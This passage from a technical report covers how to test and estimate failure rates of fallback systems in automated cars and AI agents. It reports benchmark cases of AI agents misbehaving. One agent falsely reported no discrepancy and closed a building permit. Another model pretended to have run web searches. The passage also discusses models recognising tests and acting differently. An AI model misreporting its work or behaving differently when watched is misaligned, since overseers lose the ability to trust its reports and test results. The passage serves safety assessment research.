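| Types of scenario | A lorry cuts in, or traffic ahead stops | Anything broken in the car itself |
| Faults | The lidar stops, or the steering weakens | Traffic that makes the fault dangerous |
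| Combinations of fault, situation and moment | The lidar stops in heavy rain while the car is changing lanes | Anything missing from the lists that the makers combined |

BSI's *Road vehicles test scenarios for automated driving systems*, a standard for evaluating test scenarios, deals with coverage of the system's requirements and operating domain. For normal driving, makers may need to cover little more than domain features and scenario types, because the car's parts are working. But DGITM (2022), the French government's transport directorate, lists the performance of fallback strategies among the things makers should demonstrate, along with normal driving and accident avoidance. A fallback often starts because something has broken, so tests of a fully working car leave out many of the conditions in which the fallback has to work.

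The fallback's task also depends on when the fault occurs, even if the fault and the road are the same. If the lidar fails on an empty stretch of motorway, the car can slow down and pull over, but if it fails halfway through a lane change, the fallback must determine whether to finish the change without the car's best sensor.

### Breaking the car on purpose

Engineers test these combinations by fault injection, in which they deliberately cause a fault and watch what the system does. In a simulator they can freeze a sensor's readings, add noise to an image, block part of the camera's view or flip a bit in the computer's memory. On a test track they can unplug a cable. If they instead waited for a fault in a lidar that fails once in 10,000 hours, they would get about one test for every 14 months of non-stop driving, and they couldn't choose when it happened.

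*Enhancing Safety Assurance for Automated Driving Systems by Supporting Operation Simulation* (Su, Kang and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to choose which combinations to run. The method models the car and its surroundings. One program learns by trial and error which surroundings are dangerous, and another searches the model of the car for the parts that matter in those conditions. A simulator then runs the two together with injected faults.

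In a small example from Su and colleagues, a car's object detector worked well by day and at dawn, but not when something blocked the camera's view. They want cars to reach a minimal risk condition despite such faults, but the example tests only the detector. To support a claim about the fallback, engineers would have to continue each run until the car stopped, then check where it stopped and what it did on the way.

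The number of runs grows quickly but can still be manageable. With 30 faults, 200 situations and 20 moments, there are 120,000 combinations. At a minute each, that is 2,000 hours of simulated driving, which a company with a few hundred computers can do in an afternoon. Testing two faults together would take another 1.74 million runs, because there are 435 possible pairs.

Injected faults also have to resemble real ones. It is easy to simulate a lidar that stops sending data, but harder to simulate a cracked lidar that keeps reporting an empty road, which is probably more dangerous.

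Fault injection may be harder in newer designs where a single AI model does the whole driving task. Such a car may have no separate object detector for engineers to break, though they can still break its cameras and brakes. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan asked the UN drafting group in October 2026 to consider these designs. Japan's concerns include that the model's decisions are hard to inspect and its behaviour is hard to reproduce.

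### Why testing every pair is not enough

Suppose the makers describe each test by ten factors, such as rain, light, speed, the state of the lidar and the traffic in the next lane, and give each factor four possible values. There are then 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, different tests.

They could settle for covering every pair of values, such as heavy rain with a failed lidar. Ten factors form 45 pairs, and each pair of factors has 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of values, which makes 720 pairs of values in total. A single test covers 45 of these, so about 30 well-chosen tests can cover all 720. Engineers call this pairwise testing. It is popular for ordinary software because many bugs need only one or two conditions to appear.

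A fallback can easily fail only when three conditions occur together. Suppose the car pulls over safely in heavy rain with a failed lidar, in heavy rain with a lorry alongside, and with a failed lidar and a lorry alongside, but hits the lorry when all three conditions hold. With ten factors that each take four values, there are 120 ways to choose three factors and 64 combinations of values for each choice, which makes 7,680 triples. One test covers 120 triples, so 30 tests cover at most 3,600, fewer than half. The makers could truthfully report that they had covered every pair and still be more likely than not to have missed the crash.

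Pairwise testing is a poor basis for a claim about fallbacks, because a combination of fault, situation and moment is a triple. Covering every triple takes at least 64 tests, and in practice perhaps one or two hundred, which is still manageable. Even the full million combinations can be tested in simulation. If each run lasts 40 seconds, 500 computers running in real time would finish in about a day. But with 20 factors there are over a trillion combinations, so the makers again have to choose which ones to test.

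The grid can hide problems. If "moderate" rain means 4 to 10 mm an hour and every test uses 5, the tests don't show what happens at 9. The factors also depend on one another. In April 2026 the research group WMG proposed an amendment to the UN draft guidance on this point, because dependencies exist between particular values as well as between attributes of the operating domain (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). Makers can save a lot of work by leaving out impossible combinations, such as bright sunshine at midnight. They should be more cautious about leaving out unusual ones, since low sun on a wet road in heavy rain does happen and makes it very hard for cameras to see.

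### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448, the standard on hazards in a car's design, divides scenarios according to whether the makers know about them and whether the car is safe in them. This gives four groups:

- **Known and safe.** The makers have evidence that the car copes.
- **Known and unsafe.** The makers can change the design or restrict the operating domain.
- **Unknown and unsafe.** Nobody has thought of these scenarios, and the car would do something dangerous in them.
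- **Unknown and safe.** The car would cope, although nobody has checked.

Under the standard, makers should shrink both unsafe groups until the remaining risk is acceptable. A fallback can help with the known unsafe scenarios. The car in the flash flood still can't drive through water, but if it reliably stops before reaching it, the scenario moves from unsafe to safe.

Tests and road trials turn unknown scenarios into known ones, but the number of scenarios in a company's database doesn't show how many are missing. A database of 50,000 scenarios may cover nearly everything or contain only variations on one event, such as a lorry cutting in.

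### Estimating what nobody has seen

There is a way to estimate how often something new will turn up, using the things that have turned up only once. It is called the Good-Turing estimate, after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing. If a record contains N demands, and n₁ types of demand appear in it exactly once, then the chance that the next demand is of a type not yet in the record is approximately:

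n₁ / N

Suppose a company has recorded 2,000 demands on its cars' fallback, and 14 types of demand appear exactly once. The estimate is 14 / 2,000, or 0.7 per cent.

This works because the next real demand relates to the record in nearly the same way as a demand picked at random from the 2,000 relates to the other 1,999. The picked demand's type is absent from the other 1,999 only if that type appeared once in the record. This is true of 14 demands, so the chance that the next demand is of a new type is about 14 in 2,000.

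At the illustrative rate of one demand every 1,000 hours, the company would encounter about seven demands of unseen types in a million hours. If the car has no trigger for any of them, and one miss in ten causes harm, as before, they add 0.7 harms, a third of the illustrative car's total of 2.1.

The estimate depends on several assumptions, and driving strains all of them:

- **Each demand is independent of the others.** If a power cut makes 300 cars stop at dark traffic lights, the record shows 300 demands of one type, although there was only one event. Counted by events, the record has 1,701 entries and 15 types that appear once, and the estimate rises to 0.88 per cent.
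- **The future resembles the past.** A record from California says little about the first winter in Oslo, and a software update can create new kinds of demand overnight.
- **The record includes the demands that the car missed.** A company that logs only the times its cars fell back will leave out exactly the types that its triggers don't recognise.
- **The types were fixed beforehand.** If "animal on the road" is one type, it has probably appeared many times. If deer, dogs and escaped horses are separate types, more of them will appear only once and the estimate will be higher.

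A manufacturer could exploit the last assumption by defining the types so broadly that the estimate falls to zero, so an assessor should ask who chose the types and when. Chance also affects the estimate, since the 14 could easily have been 9 or 20, which would have given 0.45 or 1 per cent. The formula estimates only how often new types appear, so it can't show whether the next one will be harmless or as serious as a child in the road.

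Even so, it is one of the few ways to quantify unknown scenarios, and a manufacturer that keeps honest records can calculate it quickly. It also gives a rough rule for when to stop looking for new scenarios. If another 1,000 hours of trials still reveal several new types of scenario, the manufacturer has little basis for claiming good coverage.

### What the UN drafters have settled on

Under the 2026 UN rules, regulators audit the manufacturer's analysis to make sure that its scenarios cover reasonably foreseeable conditions, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The rules leave the question of how much coverage is enough to the accompanying guidance.

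In April 2026 the European Commission proposed judging coverage by four items and how they depend on each other: the operating environment, the behaviours the vehicle must be capable of, the types of scenario, and compliance with traffic rules. The Commission acknowledges in a footnote that no single item is enough to document coverage robustly, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The four items don't include faults. A manufacturer could count "pulls over with a failed lidar" as a behaviour, but one that only worked through the list might never test how the vehicle responds to a fault.

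The Commission's separate proposal on fallback tests, as GlobalAutoRegs summarises it, ties "sufficient" to the scope of the tests and leaves out statistical sample sizes. This is defensible for coverage, because no sample size can make up for testing the wrong scenarios. A thousand successful stops in dry weather, for example, are no evidence about rain. But how often a fallback fails in a given situation is a statistical question, and the manufacturer still has to answer it in its safety case. In a proposal of the same date about the people who take part in tests, the Commission did encourage manufacturers to show the calculations behind the number of participants, and said that they shouldn't test only on engineers.

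Two other proposals would let assessors check which situations the manufacturer thought to test, as well as the results. GlobalAutoRegs reports that SAE wanted assessors to be able to name situations missing from the manufacturer's tests and ask for more evidence. The Commission proposed that assessors could run their own tests inside the operating domain, at its boundary or outside it. Tests at the boundary and outside it are the most useful for assessing a fallback, because that is where the car is supposed to need one.

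According to GlobalAutoRegs, the drafters considered several options for how manufacturers should identify the most critical scenarios but couldn't agree on one, and in the summer the group responsible proposed deleting the explanation of how to do this and relying on UN guidelines from 2024. A manufacturer that tests some scenarios more heavily than others will therefore have to defend its own ranking.

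None of this wording is final. The drafters worked through nearly 60 requests for changes at a meeting in July, and GlobalAutoRegs lists a further version, dated 13 November, that went to the World Forum that month. The April proposals are evidence of how the drafters were thinking, and a manufacturer should check them against the adopted text before citing them. The guidance also creates no new obligations, so a manufacturer that followed every explanation in it would still have to show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk.

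The drafters' parent group also set up a task force in September on sharing information about scenarios. Sharing this information could help more than better wording. A type of demand that one company has seen once in 2,000 demands may be familiar to another, and a shared record would be larger than any one company's.

### Scenarios written by AI

A car maker can at least start a list of the types of weather, roads and vehicles. An AI agent's possible inputs and actions can't be divided into ten factors with four values each, because its input is mostly text, which can be about anything, and an agent that can run commands can do almost anything a computer can.

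One response is to have AI models write the scenarios. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) divides unsafe behaviour by agents into five broad risks and 16 narrower ones, such as drifting away from the original goal or failing to stop when interrupted. For each narrower risk, people wrote seven complete scenarios, which GPT-5.4 used to generate 100 more. Another model scored the generated scenarios for quality, and the researchers kept 60, limiting how many covered similar subjects. Including the original seven, there are 67 scenarios per narrower risk and 1,072 in all.

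Software then runs each scenario. GPT-5.4 plays a user who pressures the agent, the agent calls simulated tools, and a judge, also GPT-5.4, decides after at most four turns whether the agent behaved unsafely. In one scenario, the agent handles building permits. According to a summary, a building has passed all its inspections, but the records show that a fire inspection is still pending. The agent reads the records but, after two more messages from an impatient user, reports no discrepancy and closes the permit.

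Jia and colleagues ran 12 agents through every scenario twice, once with instructions that said the agent was trusted to work independently and once with instructions that warned it against going beyond its normal operations. The judge found 47.1 per cent of the 25,728 runs unsafe. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were below 10 per cent, and Llama 3.3 70B was above 80. Misleading information, as in the permit case, led to the highest share of unsafe runs, at 77.9 per cent. The warning helped most models, but less against misleading information and long tasks than against most other risks.

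This is far more variety than a small team could write by hand, and the even spread over 16 risks keeps the easy ones from making up most of the set. But several things limit its use in a coverage claim about fallbacks.

The largest gap is that the simulated tools don't fail. Jia and colleagues leave tool failures to future work, so their scenarios cover pressure and bad information but not a database that locks halfway through a job or a tool that reports success and does nothing. Ma and colleagues did introduce faults in their study of agents that work around safeguards, but in only 12 types of task. Nobody seems to have combined a large set of situations with a large set of faults, which is necessary to support a claim about fallbacks.

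Four-turn tests also cover few of the points at which an agent might stop. Jia and colleagues ran ten-turn tests on 180 of the scenarios, but an agent moving 40,000 customer records may take hundreds of steps, and stopping after the third is very different from stopping after the three-hundredth.

Each risk has the same number of scenarios and a simulated user pushes the agent towards a mistake, so the 47.1 per cent doesn't estimate how often agents go wrong in ordinary work. The Good-Turing estimate doesn't work here either, because it needs a sample of real demands and these scenarios are a sample of what GPT-5.4 writes when given seven examples. If they leave out an old script that emails customers, another 10,000 scenarios from the same model may leave it out too. GPT-5.4 also plays the user and is the main judge, which makes it more likely that all three roles miss the same problems.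 Three other models also judged the runs, and most pairs of judges agreed on more than 85 per cent of them, but comparing verdicts can't reveal a missing scenario.

Developers should treat generated scenarios as useful for finding failures but as weak evidence that few remain. A failure in one of these scenarios is evidence against the fallback, but passing them all mostly shows that the fallback handles risks that somebody had already identified.

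### When limited tools make coverage possible

A developer can sometimes list everything an agent may do, even without being able to list everything it may read. Suppose the agent moving customer records has only five tools, which let it read a record, write one to the new database, set one aside, ask the engineer, or stop. The developer lists six ways a tool call can go wrong, such as timing out, writing half a record, or reporting success without doing anything. There are 12 known record formats, and four moments that matter, from before the first write to the final switch between databases. That makes 5 × 6 × 12 × 4 = 1,440 combinations. At two minutes each, one computer can run them all in two days. Agents don't always behave the same way twice, so each combination needs repeats, but running each one ten times would take 20 computers only a day.

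The claim is then that the agent can affect the company only through these five tools, whatever it reads, and that the developer has tested the fallback with every listed fault in each tool. A strange note in a customer's record may still confuse the agent, but it can't give the agent any other tools.

This works only if software outside the model enforces the list and each tool does something narrow. A tool that runs any command the agent types is only one entry on the list, but its effects are unlimited. A tool for sending free text to colleagues is nearly as bad, since they may act on what they read. Existing systems can also give a narrow tool effects the developer doesn't expect, such as when writing a record triggers the forgotten email script. Somebody therefore has to trace what happens after each write, preferably by running it on a copy of the whole system.

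Long tasks need a further restriction, because a fallback that works after one sequence of tool calls may fail after another. With five tools, there are about 95 trillion possible sequences of 20 calls. The developer can avoid most of this variation by splitting the job into small batches, each with its own database transaction and a fresh session of the agent. Every batch then starts from nearly the same state, so tests of one batch are decent evidence about the next. Without such resets, tests of the 1,440 combinations cover only the points in the task that the developer happened to choose.

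Restricting tools covers some failures much better than others. Jia and colleagues note that permissions and sandboxes can contain clear violations of authority to some extent, while drifting goals and misplaced trust in bad information depend more on the agent's own judgement. In the permit case, the tool that closes a permit could have checked for pending inspections and refused, whatever the user had said. But the agent also falsely wrote in a summary that it had found no discrepancy, which its permissions allowed. The agent moving records can likewise write 3 April where the customer meant 4 March, using a permitted tool and a valid format, without any component failing. For errors like these, the developer still has to argue about what the agent might read, and the coverage claim is about as weak as before.

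## Estimating how often the fallback fails

A fallback that fails once in 50 demands and one that fails once in 5,000 could both pass the same short series of tests, even if the tests cover all the right situations. So the makers also need to estimate how often the fallback fails.

Ordinary driving is a slow way to measure how often the fallback fails. The illustrative car meets one demand every 1,000 hours, so 100 test cars running day and night would take almost three and a half years to meet 3,000 demands. Accident records also leave out failures that cause no harm. The car misses ten demands in a million hours, but only one miss in ten causes harm, so there is a 35 per cent chance that none of them hurts anyone. The makers therefore have to create demands themselves, by injecting faults or steering the car towards the edge of its operating domain, and count how often the fallback fails.

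### The rule of three

Suppose they create n demands and the fallback works every time. If it really fails with probability p, and each demand is independent of the others, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The makers look for the value of p at which a clean result would have had only a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

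p ≈ 3/n

By the statistical rule of three, after 3,000 demands without a failure, the makers can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the fallback fails less than once in 1,000 demands. After 300, they can claim only that it fails less than once in 100.

*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains that the 95 per cent means a clean result would have had at most a 5 per cent chance if the real rate were above the bound. It is easy to misread the figure as the probability that the claim is true.

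If the fallback fails a few times, the makers instead look for the rate at which so few failures would have had a 5 per cent chance:

| Failures | Upper bound after 3,000 demands | Demands needed to support 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 1.6 in 1,000 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 2.1 in 1,000 | 6,300 |
| 3 | 2.6 in 1,000 | 7,800 |

The developers have to choose the number of tests in advance. If they keep testing until the fallback handles 3,000 demands in a row without failing, they will eventually succeed even with a poor fallback. They also can't repair a fault and then delete the failure from the record, because the repaired version hasn't been through the earlier tests.

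The number of demands needed rises quickly as the claimed failure rate falls. Showing a rate below 1 in a million takes 3 million demands without a failure. Multiplying the modest failure rates of two separate systems can support such a claim with less testing, but only if the two fail independently.

### The same calculation for whole vehicles

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this reasoning to whole vehicles. They started from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that driverless cars were no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 mph. Measuring the death rate to within 20 per cent would take about 8.8 billion miles and 96 deaths. They concluded that makers couldn't establish safety by test driving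 alone before putting the cars on sale.

At the time, Google's fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles autonomously. Its successor, Waymo, reports more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, almost exactly RAND's figure. But RAND's calculation assumes no deaths and a constant failure rate, and Waymo has changed its software over those miles.

At 25 mph, 270 million miles takes about 11 million hours, during which the illustrative car would face about 11,000 demands. The operator of a large fleet can therefore learn a good deal about the fallback from ordinary driving, but only after the fleet has been carrying passengers for years.

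### Testing rare demands more heavily

The rule of three also assumes that the test demands are representative, meaning that each kind of demand makes up about the same share of the tests as it does of demands on the road. Tests that makers design usually don't meet this assumption. For example, a grid of injected faults may give a lidar failure in a blizzard the same weight as one on a dry afternoon.

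Stratified sampling corrects for this. The makers sort demands into classes, test each class separately, and multiply each class's failure rate by its share of real demands. Suppose they run 1,000 tests in each of two classes:

| Class | Share of real demands | Failures in 1,000 tests | Contribution to the overall rate | Upper bound on that contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 99% | 0 | 0 | about 0.003 |
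| Rare | 1% | 20 | 0.0002 | about 0.0003 |

Most of the remaining uncertainty is in the common class, where 1,000 tests without a failure still allow a failure rate as high as 3 in 1,000. The makers already know roughly how much the rare class adds, although its 20 failures will probably get all the attention. If they want a tighter bound, they should run their next 2,000 tests on the common class. They should also investigate the 20 failures, since those may be the ones most likely to hurt somebody.

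Ordinary driving can show what share of demands falls into each class long before a fleet has had enough failures to estimate how often they happen. The overall estimate depends heavily on these shares. If the rare class makes up 5 per cent of demands instead of 1, its contribution rises to 0.001.

Importance sampling does the same job without fixed classes. Say that situation x comes up with probability p(x) on the road. The makers draw their tests from a different distribution, q(x), which favours difficult situations, and count each failure with the weight:

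p(x)/q(x)

They add up the weights of all the failures and divide by the number of tests. In the example, half of the 2,000 tests came from each class, so a failure in the rare class has a weight of 0.01/0.5, or 0.02. Twenty of these failures have a total weight of 0.4, and dividing that by 2,000 again gives 0.0002. A failure in the common class would have a weight of 0.99/0.5, or 1.98, so it would count as much as 99 failures in the rare class.

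That ratio is also the method's weakness. If the tests almost never include a situation that is fairly common on the road, the estimate can look steady for thousands of runs and then jump when the fallback fails in that situation. If the tests never include it, the estimate will be too low, and the error won't be visible in the results.

### Starting from prior confidence

Developers usually know something about the fallback before testing begins, from code reviews or experience with similar systems. Bayesian inference combines this knowledge with the test results to give a probability that the failure rate is below the bound. But it normally needs a complete prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and hardly anyone can justify one.

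*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) describes a way round this, called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only a limited belief, such as 80 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. The calculation then uses the prior that is least favourable to the system among those that fit this belief.

Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, apply this to a monitor that can switch a driverless vehicle to its fallback. Let c be the assessor's prior confidence that the failure rate is no higher than an engineering target p₀, and let p₁ be the looser bound that the makers want to claim. In the worst case, the rate is exactly p₀ with probability c, and otherwise just above p₁. After n clean demands, the confidence that the rate is within p₁ is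 at least:

c(1 − p₀)ⁿ / [c(1 − p₀)ⁿ + (1 − c)(1 − p₁)ⁿ]

With a target of 1 in 10,000 and a bound of 1 in 1,000, reaching 95 per cent confidence takes this many clean demands:

| Prior confidence in the target | Clean demands needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 70% | 2,330 |
| 80% | 1,730 |
| 90% | 830 |
| 95% | 0 |

An assessor who starts out 90 per cent confident needs only about a quarter of the tests that the rule of three requires. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), by Bloomfield and colleagues for Dstl, suggests that a saving of this kind could make it feasible to test autonomous vehicles. But an assessor who starts at 50 per cent needs more tests than the rule requires, and one who starts at 95 per cent needs none. The higher the prior confidence, the more the safety case depends on the reasons for it. The makers also can't use the same tests both to justify the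 prior and as new evidence.

Salako and Muhammad show that if the monitor misses one real danger, and the assessor can't rule out that a good monitor would never do so, worst-case confidence drops to zero and no number of later successes restores it. Confidence can recover if the assessor has evidence that even good monitors occasionally both miss dangers and raise false alarms. In one of the cases Salako and Muhammad study, though, recovery takes about a thousand times as many clean results as the makers would calculate from a log that doesn't record the type of failure. Such a log can therefore make a system look much better than it is, even when the assessor tries to be cautious.

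### Showing that a simulator is credible

Creating 3,000 demands on a test track is slow and expensive, so makers run most of them in simulation. They then have to show that the simulated car fails when the real one would.

The developers can't support a claim that the simulator wrongly reports success in fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands just by counting errors. They would have to repeat 3,000 demands with a real car, which is the testing they built the simulator to avoid.

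The makers learn much more from each real test if they compare its measurements with the simulator's. Suppose the simulated stopping distances are within 2 metres of the real ones in 50 track tests, including some on wet roads and worn tyres. The makers can then be fairly confident in a simulated run where the car stops 15 metres short of a lorry, but not in one where it stops 1 metre short. They can repeat the closest runs on the track. But if the simulator leaves out the spray that lorries throw onto cameras, a million simulated runs won't show how spray affects the fallback.

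For AI models, the best evidence on this comes from OpenAI. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations, had a new model write the next reply, and measured how often it misbehaved. After release, they measured how often misbehaviour occurred in real use, across about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. The forecasts were usually within a factor of two to five of the real rates.

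The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21. The simulation predicted that the model would use the web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search in 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the actual rate was 35.2. Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulated environment and the real one. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Overall, the simulation was no more accurate than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model, though it did better in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

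Agents are harder to simulate because their tools depend on the state of other systems. Williams and colleagues had one language model imitate the tools in coding tasks and asked a second to tell the imitations from the real runs. The second model mistook the imitation for the real run 11.6 per cent of the time at first. This rose to 49.5 per cent, about the rate expected from guessing, when the imitating model could consult the original run, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only network services. Access to the original run also helped it reproduce tool failures, which a test of a fallback needs to include.

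*Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) points out that replayed recordings of old work stop being valid once the agent takes a path that the original run didn't, and that a simulator and the model that grades the results may share blind spots. It therefore recommends confirming any simulated improvement in a small live trial. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) adds that old logs omit tasks that staff diverted by hand. If engineers kept the riskiest migrations away from the previous agent, its logs will contain few of the demands that matter most.

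### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

Even a good simulation has to be large to catch rare failures. Williams and colleagues note that a simulation of a million conversations probably won't include a failure that happens once in 10 million. Several groups have therefore looked for ways to estimate rare behaviour from smaller samples.

A model may answer the same question differently each time, so Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated the probability that each question would produce a harmful answer instead of recording whether it did. They found that if p is the highest of these probabilities, −log p tends to shrink by a constant factor with every tenfold increase in the number of questions.

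Suppose the worst of 100 questions produces a harmful answer once in a million (10^6) tries, and the worst of 1,000 does so once in 10,000 (10^4). With ten times as many questions, the exponent is two-thirds as large. If this pattern holds, the exponent for the worst of 10,000 questions is 2.67, or about 1 harmful answer in 460 tries, and the worst of 100,000 produces about 1 in 60. A developer who asked the first 1,000 questions once each would almost certainly have seen no harmful answers.

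When Jones and colleagues used 900 questions to forecast the worst result among 90,000, 86 per cent of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten. They tested extrapolations of up to three orders of magnitude. The method fits a line to only the ten highest values, so an unusual sample can distort the forecast, and it assumes that the questions in the test and in real use come from the same distribution. To apply it to a fallback, a developer could measure the probability that an agent continues in each of 1,000 situations where it should stop. But Jones and colleagues mostly tested answers to single questions, so the pattern may not hold for tasks with hundreds of steps.

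Later work uses importance sampling to estimate the probability for each question. Importance sampling suits language models because software can calculate exactly how likely a model was to produce a given text, so both p(x) and q(x) are known. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) altered a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more likely, sampled from the altered model, and weighted the results to correct for the change. They estimated probabilities of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, and generally needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than they would have by repeatedly sampling the original model.

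Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, instead changed the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and estimated events as rare as one in a billion. In the tests that were easiest to verify, this was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling for the rarest group of events. The estimates are still rough. For events rarer than 1 in 10 million on the smaller of the two models, they could be off by a factor of about 16, even excluding the worst 5 per cent of runs.

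Long tasks are a problem for both methods, because the weight for a whole text is the product of the weights for each token, or fragment of a word. If each token's weight is off by 1 per cent in the same direction, the weight after 1,000 tokens is off by a factor of about 21,000. An agent may produce far more than 1,000 tokens in one task. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't require building a second model. It samples from the original model and repeatedly shifts sampling effort towards unfinished texts that seem likely to end in the rare event.

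*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reports that existing estimators can still be biased, or collapse to zero, when events are extremely rare. A false estimate of zero is about the worst error a safety case could contain. For now, these methods are better at finding failures than at estimating how often an agent's fallback fails.

### Repeated runs, changing prompts and new models

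The rule of three needs independent demands, and agent runs can easily look independent when they aren't. Suppose a developer runs 60 scenarios 50 times each, and the agent stops correctly in all 3,000 runs. If the scenario entirely determines whether the agent stops, the developer has really done only 60 tests, and the bound on the failure rate is 5 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent. The correct bound is probably between the two. Angell and colleagues found that harmless rewording of a request could change the chance of a harmful answer by orders of magnitude, so a developer usually learns more from testing new situations than from repeating old ones.

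Some repetition is still necessary. When Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful questions to Llama 3.1 8B once each, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6 per cent of them. After it had answered each question 10,000 times, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent of them.

More data doesn't remove doubts about independence. Salako and Muhammad calculated the worst-case confidence for an assessor who isn't sure that successive results are independent. As clean results accumulate, this confidence rises at first and then falls towards zero, because a very long clean run may only mean that conditions have stayed easy.

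The requests people make of an agent also change over time. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical misbehaviour varied more while one model was in service than between that model and the next, although changes to the models' standing instructions may explain some of this. A bound on the fallback's failure rate may therefore not hold a few months later, even if the model is unchanged.

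When the developer replaces the model, the count starts again. Salako and Muhammad likewise limit their results to the period between significant software updates. If one task in 1,000 needs a fallback, an agent has to do 3 million tasks to meet 3,000 demands. A company that runs 10,000 tasks a day would wait 300 days, which is longer than many models stay in service. Testing on created demands is much faster. At two minutes each, 20 computers can run 3,000 of them in five hours, so a developer, unlike a car maker with a test track, can repeat the whole set after every update.

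### Models that recognise a test

A language model may notice that it is being tested and act differently than it would in deployment. If it does, its failure rate in tests is not a reliable estimate of its failure rate in deployment. A cracked lidar doesn't pose this problem, because it fails in the same way whether or not anyone is testing it.

When asked, models can usually identify whether a run was a test. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 complete records of its own runs and asked it to judge each one. It classified 98.9 to 100 per cent of runs from traditional tests as tests, along with 5.38 per cent of real conversations. The clues were mostly obvious, such as exam-style questions.

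In the worst case, the model stops properly only because it recognises a test. If it mistakes at most 1.1 per cent of test runs for real use, then 3,000 runs without a failure include at most 33 that show how it behaves outside tests. The upper bound on the failure rate is then 3/33, or about 9 per cent, instead of 3/3,000, or 0.1 per cent.

The worst case may be far from what happens in practice. A model that can spot a test when asked won't necessarily think about whether it is being tested while it works. In 1.2 to 26.8 per cent of alignment test runs, GPT-5.2 mentioned in its reasoning that it was being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues in which models behaved much the same even when they said they were being tested.

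That is only partly reassuring, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could distinguish test prompts from real ones using the internal activity of each of the six models studied. *A Calibrated Instrument* reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

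Test results can be biased in either direction. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model may behave well because it thinks somebody is watching, or badly because it thinks its actions have no consequences. The Claude models that broke into real companies had been told to attack what they believed was a simulation. A developer therefore can't assume that test results give a cautious estimate of the failure rate.

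More realistic tests help. In the replayed conversations, Williams and colleagues found rates of test recognition within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use. For the agent moving customer records, the developer could copy real migration jobs and insert a fault partway through, such as a locked database or a batch of ambiguous dates. A separate copy of the model could judge whether each run looks like a test. If 2,000 of 3,000 clean runs look real to that copy, the developer can report a bound of 3/2,000, or 0.15 per cent, for those runs alone. This bound is weaker than the 0.1 per cent from all 3,000 runs, but it is easier to defend.

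Whether the model recognises a test matters only where the fallback depends on the model's judgement. A program that checks whether a required field is empty does the same thing in a test as in real use. If it catches all of 3,000 varied faulty records, the rule of three applies with few reservations until somebody changes the program or the records stop resembling those in the test.

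## Whether the fallback fails together with the main system

A car maker that wants to show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 needs 30,000 tests without a failure under the rule of three. Testing two systems separately would take fewer tests if they failed independently. Suppose the main driving software mishandles one hazard in 100, and a fallback that should then stop the car also fails once in 100. Multiplying these rates gives a joint failure rate of 1 in 10,000, and 300 tests of each system without a failure would support the two individual rates.

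This works only if the systems fail independently, meaning that the fallback is no more likely to fail when the main software has failed than at any other time. Without that assumption, the calculation is:

P(both fail) = P(main fails) × P(fallback fails, given that the main has failed)

Testing the fallback across all hazards doesn't measure how often it fails when the main system has failed. In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) explain that this rate tends to be higher than the fallback's average failure rate because some situations are hard for any software. Suppose one hazard in ten is hard, perhaps because of low sun on a wet road, and each system independently fails in 10 per cent of the hard cases and none of the easy ones. Each then fails in 1 in 100 hazards overall. Multiplying those two rates gives 1 in 10,000, but both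 systems fail in 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 of all hazards, or 1 in 1,000, even if they share no cables, sensors or code.

Experiments with separately developed programs have repeatedly shown that engineers can't assume the programs will fail independently. Littlewood and Rushby think some people have drawn too gloomy a conclusion from this. Airbus flight controls that use diverse software have apparently had no critical failure in very long service. A second system usually helps, but it is hard to say by how much.

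### The beta-factor

Engineers often estimate the effect of shared causes with the beta-factor model. It splits a system's failures into a fraction β that comes from causes shared with the other system, and a remainder that is independent. If each system fails with probability p, the probability that both fail is:

βp + [(1 − β)p]²

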